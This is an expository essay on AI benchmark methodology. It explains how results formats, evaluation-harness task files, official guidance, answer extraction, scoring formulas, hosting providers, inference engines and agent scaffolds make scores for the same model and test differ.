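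Even the syntax is still unsettled. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the project, collected comments on the schema in July 2026, and its *Review summary* lists 79, all open. The metric identifier drew the most comments, with nine. Contributors had also used the field for the evaluator's relationship to the model inconsistently. Another complaint was that a score for one language and an average over all languages look like the same kind of entry, so software that reads the records cannot reliably distinguish them. Such problems are normal in a young format and easier to fix than the lack of a scoring rule.

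### A test written as code

A task definition in lm-evaluation-harness fixes much more. It is a file that tells the framework where to find the items, how to word the prompt and how to score the output. For the science test, part of the file might look roughly like this:

```
repeats: 5
filter_list:
  - name: last-letter
    filter:
      - function: regex
        regex_pattern: "\\b([A-D])\\b"
        group_select: -1
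metric_list:
  - metric: exact_match
    aggregation: mean
    higher_is_better: true
```

The filter finds every standalone letter from A to D in the model's reply, and `group_select: -1` keeps the last one. The metric compares that letter with the key, and the framework averages the marks over the items. Changing `-1` to `0` would make the filter keep the first letter, so the reply "A good guess would be nitrogen, so B" would be scored as A and lose its mark. Everyone who runs the same version of this file on the same reply gets the same mark, because the scoring rule is a program.

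Users still need to know the defaults. The file above has the framework ask each question five times, and lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring and Metrics*, a page of its documentation, lists three ways to combine the attempts. One keeps only the first attempt, one takes the mean, and the third, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed. With *n* attempts, of which *c* were correct, the usual formula is:

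pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. Suppose the model gets the atmosphere question wrong at the first attempt but right in three of the other four. Keeping the first attempt gives a score of 0, and taking the mean gives 0.6. For *k* = 2, the formula gives 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The default is to keep the first attempt, so running five attempts does not make a laboratory's score steadier unless it changes the setting.

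An Every Eval Ever record of this run would preserve less than the file contains. Batzner and colleagues describe a converter that keeps the names of the metric and the filter, here "exact_match" and "last-letter". To learn what "last-letter" does, a reader would have to find the right version of the task file. The number of worked examples in the prompt has no field of its own, so the converter puts it in a field for additional details.

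Code also has limits as a specification. Users can override a task's settings and write custom scorers, including ones that call a judge model. The score then depends on how that model interprets its instructions. Code also determines the score without showing that it is the right one. If a deception test used a judge model with a hastily written one-paragraph prompt, that paragraph would in practice be the test's definition of deception.

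### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to supply some of the missing explanation. Their system combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and basic facts about models, and displays them on a website. Each benchmark description has fields for the goal, the limitations, and how to calculate and interpret the metric. A language model drafts the text from papers and online catalogues, and a further check flags statements that don't match the source material.

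The cards therefore address meaning, but in free prose. A program can't easily tell whether two laboratories followed the same paragraph, and two careful readers may understand it differently, as happened with SQL's isolation levels.

Each card also displays four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the basic settings for a rerun are present.
- Completeness: how much of a list of 28 fields has an entry.
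- Provenance: whether the developer or an outside party reported the result, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than a threshold of 5%.

The reproducibility signal requires less information than its name suggests. For an ordinary test, it requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For an agent test, it also requires the framework, the agent software's plan, and limits such as the time allowed. A result could pass with no prompt or scoring rule recorded. Even so, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their collection lacked at least one required field. No agent test had a recorded plan or limits.

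Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations, more than the average of 23% filled in Batzner and colleagues' repository would suggest, probably because each combination counts equally here, whereas the 23% average weights each format equally. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries had none of the basic fields filled in, while the outsiders' had 16.6% filled in on average. Benchmark documentation had a median completeness of only 10.7%.

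Reuel and colleagues call their design "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist". They give no grades and set no pass mark, partly because earlier schemes that made evaluators fill in long forms never caught on. On the project's website, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, developers are asked to disclose items such as the reasoning budget, framework version and context handling. The only consequence of ignoring the request is a visible gap on the card.

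### Official guidance

Government bodies have mostly written about how to conduct and report a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March and describes the practices as voluntary. An international guide from July 2026 still cited the January draft.

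NIST has been reluctant to prescribe methods. Its *ARIA Program Companion Document*, written for an earlier testing programme, states that the agency "does not define measurement thresholds" or choose metrics for outside evaluators. NIST has been more definite about statistics. AI 800-3, a companion report from February 2026, presents a way to estimate "generalized accuracy", roughly how well a model would do on the wider class of questions from which a benchmark's items come. This addresses one ambiguity, since a score of 86% could describe performance on a particular hundred items or on school science in general. It doesn't help evaluators decide which answers are correct.

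The July guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The guide is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other companies' models) that use existing tests.

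Under the network's main rule about comparisons, an evaluator should always score models with the same criteria, rubrics (written marking schemes) and graders, but may vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This is because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. If a model fails the science test because it misinterprets the instruction to reply with a letter, its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of science. If the aim is to study the effect of a particular prompt, the evaluator should keep the prompts and settings the same too.

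This is a stronger rule about meaning than anything in the Every Eval Ever schema, but it applies only within a single evaluator's comparison. The network wants scores to be comparable across models, versions and points in time. It doesn't require two organisations to use the same rubric, and it allows each to refine its rubric after seeing some early outputs, so two laboratories could both follow the rule and still mark the same answer differently.

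The advice on dividing up the test items has a similar effect. Evaluators should not tune their prompts on the items that produce the final score, because that would inflate the score. As a starting point, the network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results on the other 20–30%. If the benchmark has no ready-made split, the evaluator makes one and documents it. If two laboratories each chose 25 of the 100 science items at random for the final score, on average only about six items would be in both sets. Holding items back makes each laboratory's score more trustworthy, but it also makes the scores harder to compare unless the laboratories share the split.

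Much of the remaining advice is about documentation. Evaluators should record the model and code versions, the provider, the temperature, the reasoning effort, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how they combined repeated attempts. If they use a judge model, they should compare its scores with human scores on a representative sample.

The network leaves several kinds of evaluation out of scope:

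- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- Agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools or works through long tasks.
- Red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Human uplift studies, which measure whether an AI system makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search.

The guide covers automated tests, largely of capabilities, and the network may cover other kinds later. According to the guide, many of its practices also apply to agentic evaluations, and it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources for the rest. A test of how often a model deceives its users is a propensity evaluation, so the rule about constant scoring doesn't formally apply to it, even though evaluators are most likely to disagree about scoring on tests of this kind.

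### Two later drafts from NIST

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own objectives. It presents the resulting variety as a strength. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

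ANSI, the American standards body that adopted the first SQL standard, describes the draft in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". That makes sense for a hospital that wants to know whether a system will work on its own wards. But two hospitals could follow all four stages and end up with tests that share no item, scorer or construct. Portability is not the draft's aim, although NIST has also begun testing some models centrally on hidden data, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

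NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from 24 November, covers uplift studies, which the network left out. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and until NIST finalises it, evaluators have only a provisional official text for this kind of study. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses in some places where it used to write "AI". The draft comes from NIST's CAISSI, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) spells out as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

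### Field by field

The table compares a results format, a test written as code and a piece of official guidance. "Free" means the evaluator chooses, and "fixed by default" means the task file contains a value that a user can override.

| Element | Every Eval Ever record | lm-evaluation-harness task | Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| File layout | fixed | fixed | unaddressed |
| Test items | free, with a required field for the source | fixed by default | free, should document |
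| Prompt | free, optional field | fixed by default | free, should document |
| Temperature | free, optional field | fixed by default | free, should document |
| Service that runs the model | free, optional field | unaddressed | free, should document |
| Agent scaffold | free, optional fields | unaddressed | out of scope |
| Answer extraction | free, recorded only in the optional item file | fixed by default | unaddressed |
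| Scorer | free, optional fields | fixed by default | free, but the same for every model compared |
| Whether lower is better | required field | fixed by default | unaddressed |
| Combining attempts and items | free, partly recorded | fixed by default | free, should document |
| What counts as correct or harmful | unaddressed | fixed only through the key and scorer | free, should define in advance |

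Most of the choices in an Every Eval Ever record have a field, but this does not ensure that they are documented, because the contributor may leave the field empty. SQL-92 requires vendors to document every implementation-defined choice, so by SQL's definitions these choices are implementation-dependent. They would be implementation-defined if evaluators were required to follow the network's advice to document them.

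NIST's practices are voluntary, and the network offers its guide as best practice. The Every Eval Ever rules apply only to people who want to add a record to the repository. SQL-92 was also voluntary for most vendors, but for some years US government purchasing rules gave them a commercial reason to conform.

The main binding text in this area is the European Union's AI Act, which Batzner and colleagues read as requiring reproducible risk assessments. Developers of general-purpose models can also choose to sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code covers testing in more detail. As the network notes, its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a result should not be an artefact of a flawed set-up, should carry over to real conditions, and should be repeatable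 by another team. These requirements would not by themselves stop two signatories from using different definitions of deception.

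## How prompts, answer extraction and formulas change a score

In 2023, three programs for running MMLU gave the same model very different scores. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a known right answer, so it is the kind of test on which two laboratories should most easily agree.

### Three ways to score MMLU

Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were well below those in Meta's own paper. In Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, staff at the company behind the ranking looked for the cause. They ran eight models through lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used, through HELM, and through the code of the Berkeley team that had designed MMLU. Meta had adapted the Berkeley code for its paper. Five of the models show the pattern (scores in per cent):

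| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Someone choosing between the two largest models would have picked Falcon-40B from the lm-evaluation-harness scores and LLaMA-65B from either of the other columns. No fixed correction would have reconciled the scores, because LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under lm-evaluation-harness than under the Berkeley code, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which was near chance in the other columns, scored 7 points higher.

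The prompts differed slightly, much less than the scoring rules did. The Berkeley code and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject, while lm-evaluation-harness left out that line and put the word "Choices" before the options.

Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere, with the options A oxygen, B nitrogen, C carbon dioxide and D argon. After reading the prompt, it assigns these probabilities to the next token: 0.40 to "The", 0.25 to "B", 0.15 to "A", 0.05 each to "C" and "D", and 0.10 to everything else.

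- **Berkeley code:** it compares only the four letters. B has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the mark.
- **HELM:** it lets the model write and checks the text against the key. The most probable token is "The", so the model gets no mark.
- **lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023:** it compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "B. nitrogen".

For the full answers, suppose the probability of ". oxygen" after "A" is 0.9, but the probability of ". nitrogen" after "B" is only 0.5, because the model might write "N₂" instead. For each of the other two options, the probability is 0.9.

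| Full answer | Probability | Logarithm | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen (3 tokens) | 0.135 | **−2.00** | −0.67 | −0.222 |
| B. nitrogen (4 tokens) | 0.125 | −2.08 | **−0.52** | −0.189 |
| C. carbon dioxide (4 tokens) | 0.045 | −3.10 | −0.78 | **−0.182** |
| D. argon (3 tokens) | 0.045 | −3.10 | −1.03 | −0.388 |

The largest value in each column, shown in bold, counts as the model's answer. The plain logarithm makes the answer oxygen, which is marked wrong. An implementer who thought the plain logarithm unfair to longer answers could divide it by the number of tokens, which makes the answer nitrogen, or by the number of characters, which makes it carbon dioxide.

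HELM and the Berkeley code give different results for this item, but LLaMA-65B's overall score was almost the same under both. This is probably because the real prompts contained five worked examples, after which a capable model nearly always replies with a letter.

The effect of dividing by length also depends on the test. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompts constant and varied the scoring rule. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the sensible ending to a passage, Llama2-70B scored 64.8% on plain totals and 83.8% after division by length in characters, because plain totals favoured short endings. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same change lowered its score from 50.8% to 47.0%. Changing the rule could also reverse a ranking. On the science test OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B beat the much larger Llama2-70B 64.6% to 61.2% when the software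 compared letters, but lost 54.0% to 65.4% when the software compared full answers.

Biderman and colleagues ran a similar check on MMLU, keeping its original prompt style and changing only the strings that the software compared. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% on letters and 48.3% on full answers, while the weaker Falcon-7B scored 25.4% and 29.1%. This is the same pattern as in 2023. Biderman and colleagues suggest that weak models know many of the answers but cannot handle the lettered format. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored 26.5% on an easy science test with lettered options, but 72.4% in the cloze style, which has no letters.

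Contributors to lm-evaluation-harness soon changed its MMLU task to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. The mismatch was closer to MySQL's handling of division by zero than to the placing of nulls in SQL, because the designers' code already specified how to score an item. But nobody had to follow that code, and all three results were called "MMLU".

### Perplexity per token and per word

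Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check how much harm they have done by compressing a model. The software goes through the text, takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up the negative logarithms:

L = −Σ log P(token *i* | earlier tokens)

This total loss then has to become an average, and there are at least two ways to take it:

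token perplexity = exp(L / number of tokens)

word perplexity = exp(L / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues give both figures for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and state that each model's two figures come from the same total loss. If so, the ratio of the figures' logarithms is the number of tokens per word. For Llama-2-7B this is log 8.79 / log 5.47, or 1.28.

| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity | Implied tokens per word |
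|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

Compression that did almost no harm to Llama-2-7B would seem to have ruined it if a researcher compared the compressed model's word perplexity of 8.9 with a published token perplexity of 5.47.

Using token perplexity throughout doesn't solve the problem, because each model has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. For the same 100 words, model P's tokeniser might produce 120 tokens and model Q's 150.

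| | Total loss | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 240 | exp(240/120) = 7.4 | exp(240/100) = 11.0 |
| Q | 270 | exp(270/150) = 6.0 | exp(270/100) = 14.9 |

Q has the better token perplexity even though P gave the text a higher probability, because Q's larger total loss is spread over more tokens. Many of those tokens are easy to guess, such as the end of a word that has already begun. In the OPT and Llama figures, Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token and 72% of OPT's per word, so the order stays the same but the gap narrows. lm-evaluation-harness avoids the problem by reporting averages per word and per byte, since the number of words and bytes depends only on the text.

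If a text is longer than the model can read at once, the software has to split it into chunks. lm-evaluation-harness uses chunks that don't overlap, so the model must predict the start of each one with almost no preceding text. Biderman and colleagues point out that this favours models that can read more at once. Overlapping chunks reduce the problem but take more computation.

### Two meanings of accuracy

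Accuracy has a simpler formula than perplexity, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, but implementers do not always count the same questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a case in which the same answers score 100.0% when those the software could not read are left out and 0.2% when they are counted. One correct answer and 499 unreadable ones would produce these scores. AthenaBench, one of the audited tests, leaves out unreadable answers on a task about the severity of software flaws, which affects the scores of nine of the ten models.

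Even with an agreed count, "accuracy" remains ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, on the wider class of questions. The best estimate of each may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs.

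Suppose that a test has *n* questions and the model attempts each of them *m* times. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question, and B the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. In the simplest case:

variance of benchmark accuracy = W / (*nm*)

variance of generalised accuracy = B / *n* + W / (*nm*)

If a model always gets the same 86 out of 100 science questions right, W is zero and its benchmark accuracy is exactly 86%. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because another hundred questions might have been harder. The standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 93%. Rerunning the same questions would not narrow this interval.

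Two laboratories could therefore publish the same score with very different error bars, and both could be right. They could also disagree about whether one model is better than another. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, but not in generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. It often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

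Any claim about generalised accuracy is valid only if the questions are typical of some wider class. The formula includes no test of this, and people who write benchmarks rarely pick their questions at random.

### Rerunning HELM

A rerun can also differ from the published result when the test's name, code and formula are the same. Batzner and colleagues ran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, which each have about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared their scores with HELM's published ones item by item. They could match up the items in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

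All three failures came from one benchmark, Entity-Matching, which uses pairs of product listings. HELM builds a table of pairs and draws 1,000 at random, with a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. But a newer version of pandas, a software library for handling tables, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The item numbers still matched, so a comparison that relied on them would have treated 1,000 unrelated pairs as the same questions. Sampling this way amounts to a familiar SQL mistake, relying on row order without writing ORDER BY.

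Pythia's published score on a test of reasoning from simple facts and rules was zero. The software was set to stop at the first line break, and every reply in the published run began with one, which left every reply empty. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model locally, the replies were not empty, and some were right. HELM had apparently sent the original requests to a hosting company, Together.ai.

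Chance explains most of the mismatch on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge. The settings ask for five attempts at a temperature of 1, so the replies vary from run to run. If a model has probability *p* of earning a mark, two runs agree with probability:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This is 50% for a mark the model earns half the time and about 92% for one it earns 4% of the time. The measured agreement was also about 92% for all three models. But the published files contained only one attempt per item, although the setting was five, so the two sides did not run quite the same test.

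Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not determine their cause. Their measure is also stricter than portability requires, because two runs can disagree on 8% of the marks and still have nearly the same total if the changes roughly offset each other.

### The same model from different suppliers

Pythia's empty replies are an early example of a problem that has since grown. Many people who test a model with public weights pay a hosting company to run it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes how the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, 32 times through each of eleven providers. The median score was 93.3% at six of them, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI.

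CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its customers were arguably not using the same model. Azure's result came from outdated software that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so a tester who asked for "high" got "medium". Within a week Azure had fixed this and scored 93.3%. Amazon scored 80.0% in the new results, still four questions behind Azure on the 30-question competition.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, got similar results with several open models on GPQA-Diamond and considers the provider the largest source of variation in scores. Some providers returned empty or shortened replies, and some refused requests when traffic was heavy. These problems affected newer models more than established ones. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so the gaps are wider than a careful tester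 would report, though a careless one might well report them. An evaluation can score a failed request as zero, whereas a database returns an error message when it fails to run a query.

Running a model on one's own computers avoids the provider but still requires an inference engine, the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five models with six inference engines, keeping the model weights, prompts and hardware the same and always taking the most probable token. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama.

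Most of that gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. One penalised the model for repeating itself, which is harmful in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers. Removing this penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. The other added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. A tester who knows about these settings can change them.

The other differences are harder to remove. Engines add up long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. A tiny change can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. In the SQL standard's terms, Ollama's penalty could be implementation-defined if its makers had to document it, while the rounding is implementation-dependent.

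These differences seldom changed which model scored higher. Pape and colleagues found the same order of models as with the reference engine in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception involved two models on GPQA-Diamond that ended up 0.51 points apart, a difference of one question.

### Prompts and chance on GPQA-Diamond

The prompt seems to matter much less than it did in 2023, at least for strong models on multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI compared how four public code collections run GPQA-Diamond. Their prompts are worded differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Even so, Epoch AI reports that AI developers' published scores on this test match those from independent runs. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the average scores stayed between 74% and 80%.

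Chance could account for a spread of that size. For a model with a true score of 77%, the standard error on 198 questions is:

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

The 95% interval is therefore about 71% to 83%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 4.2 points, so a gap would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant.

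This calculation slightly overstates how much scores would differ by chance if the prompt made no difference. It includes variation from the choice of questions, which can't cause differences between settings that all use the same 198. But Epoch AI saw scores vary over about the same range when it changed nothing, so chance is still enough to explain the differences.

That doesn't prove that the prompt has no effect. A test this small could easily miss an effect of two or three points. With independent samples of questions, a tester would need about 3,400 questions in each to detect a two-point difference reliably. One model's published lead over another is often smaller than two points.

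### What still matters for recent models

Some of the old scoring problems can still appear if a tester combines incompatible choices. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the same 1,000 MMLU questions on Qwen3-14B in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1% because it compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of a chat reply, where this model does not reliably put its answer. A similar mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, changing only the order of five worked examples moved the MMLU score between 35.8% and 69.8%. That range comes from five orderings on one small model and should not be expected from the best current systems.

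Answer extraction is a more persistent problem. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and scored it with three extraction rules:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 90.4% |
| Take the number after a required marker | 87.9% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign | 54.6% |

The phrase rule often extracted a number from the middle of the working. Few testers would keep that rule after reading some of the replies, so the 2.5-point difference between the other two rules is a better guide to how much careful laboratories' scores might differ.

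How well models follow format instructions depends on the model and the task. *ABCD* (2026) reports that most models gave about 98% of their replies on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in the requested form. Two DeepSeek models did so only 70–80% of the time, mainly because of details such as missing spaces. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 36 models and found that larger ones tend to make fewer format errors. It also found that pattern-matching rules marked many correct answers wrong and changed the rankings.

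Even a leading model can lose a lot of marks when the format is demanding. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, the scorer compares answers with the key line by line, so one missing line can cause all the answers after it to be marked wrong. Simple repairs to the layout, such as removing item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose answers were already tidy gained nothing. Two laboratories could report scores 14 points apart for the same Claude Opus answers if only one of them made these repairs.

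The limit on reply length can have a still larger effect. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, and 59% of its replies hit the limit. It scored about 93% with 1,024 tokens, and raising the limit to 4,096 made no real difference. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, the model usually used all 256 tokens on reasoning before it reached an answer, and it scored 8.4%.

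For a strong recent model on a multiple-choice test, a laboratory can probably change the wording or the temperature without changing the conclusion, unless the conclusion rests on a lead of a few points. It should worry more about whether the model had room to finish, whether the provider passed on the settings, and whether the scorer could read the answer. A problem with any of these can lower the score by ten points or more, and the final score doesn't distinguish it from wrong answers. The difference is easy to see in the replies, which is a good reason to publish them with the score.

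## How agent software and computing limits change a score

A multiple-choice question usually takes a model one reply. An agent may need hundreds of steps, and the software around the model affects all of them. Suppose the task is to repair a program that prints school reports and crashes when a pupil has no mark. The model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run the program. The agent scaffold does that for it, in a loop:

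1. It builds the context, which at the start is the task, some general instructions and a description of the tools.
2. It offers tools. One scaffold may have only a command line, while another has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.
3. It parses the model's reply to find a tool call, such as a request to open the report program. If the call is malformed, the scaffold may repair it, ask again or give up.
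4. It runs the call and returns the result. After a failure it may retry, or pass the error message back to the model.
5. It summarises or drops older steps when the history gets long. If it drops the line that caused the crash, the model has to find it again.
6. It stops when the model declares the job finished, or when the steps, time or tokens run out.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop in two lines:

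action: *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*(*s*ₜ))

next state: *s*ₜ₊₁ = C(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the full state at step *t*, *c* is the scaffold's rule for what to show the model, π is the model, *o*ₜ is the result of the action, and C is the scaffold's rule for updating the state. The model appears only once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovering from errors is a property of the scaffold, not the model. That seems too strong, since a capable model can read an error message and change course if the scaffold passes the message on.

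Agent benchmarks typically leave most of this loop unspecified. In Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, each task is a folder with an instruction, a container (a packaged computing environment) and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts more than 80 benchmarks to a format with the same three parts plus a reference solution. Neither format specifies what the model sees, which tools it has or what happens after an error. A time limit specifies only one of the reasons a run can stop.

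Like SQL-92, an agent benchmark specifies an outcome and leaves the method open. A database must return the required result whichever method it uses, but an agent may fail to finish the task with a different scaffold.

### The same model with different scaffolds

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro tests agents on making changes to real software projects. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it with Scale's standard scaffold, SEAL, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The top six models under SEAL scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from the change of scaffold were about twice the gap between first and sixth place.

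The comparison slightly understates how much the choice of model matters, because the six leaders on any ranking are bound to be close together. The 9.5-point gap is also for only one model with one pair of scaffolds. The figures come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that such tools matter.

Larger gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL's results page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a set of 50 programming problems, includes these scores:

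| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 46% | 12% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 50% | 2% |

SWE-Agent is a scaffold for repairing code, while the Generalist is for many kinds of tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that these gaps between scaffolds are much larger than the spread between models under either one. The results on HAL's page don't support that claim, because models ranged from 24% to 72% with SWE-Agent alone. Most entries also rest on a single run, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 14 points. Still, chance can't explain o4-mini's fall from 50% to 2%. Perhaps o4-mini could program but could barely operate the Generalist.

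Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on the full 500-problem SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting, which selects the agent's strategy, cut GPT-4o's score on the customer service simulation *τ-bench* from 66.7% to 40.0%. The drop was four tasks out of 15, with one attempt at each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

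### A controlled grid

Public scaffolds differ in dozens of ways, so Zhang and colleagues built three of their own:

- The minimal scaffold keeps every earlier step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens. It doesn't retry failed tools or check the model's work.
- The improved scaffold keeps the context to about 32,000 tokens by summarising old steps and retrieving relevant ones. It offers fewer tools, explains errors more clearly and retries up to three times.
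- The full scaffold adds a self-check at each step, watches for repeated actions and can roll back to an earlier state.

They ran three models with each scaffold on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice, allowing 50 steps per problem and 120 seconds per step. The cells hold the average percentage solved:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
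| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model changed the score by 2.5 to 5. The highest-scoring model was different for each scaffold. In the logs, agents using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or lost track of earlier evidence. The full scaffold caught repairs that fixed one thing and broke another. These differences may explain why scores were higher with the full scaffold.

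Each pair of models can be compared across each pair of scaffolds, which gives nine comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues count six in which the models' order reverses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The others depend on leads of 2 to 5 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Averaging two runs reduces this variation, but the reversals are still much weaker evidence than the gain from the minimal scaffold to the full one, which appears for every model in both runs.

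### Splitting the variance

For a grid like this, Zhang and colleagues divide the variance of the scores into three parts:

total = model + scaffold + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' average scores, and the scaffold part is the variance of the scaffolds' average scores. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Without interaction, the gap between two models would be the same under every scaffold, so only the interaction can reverse the models' ranking from one scaffold to another.

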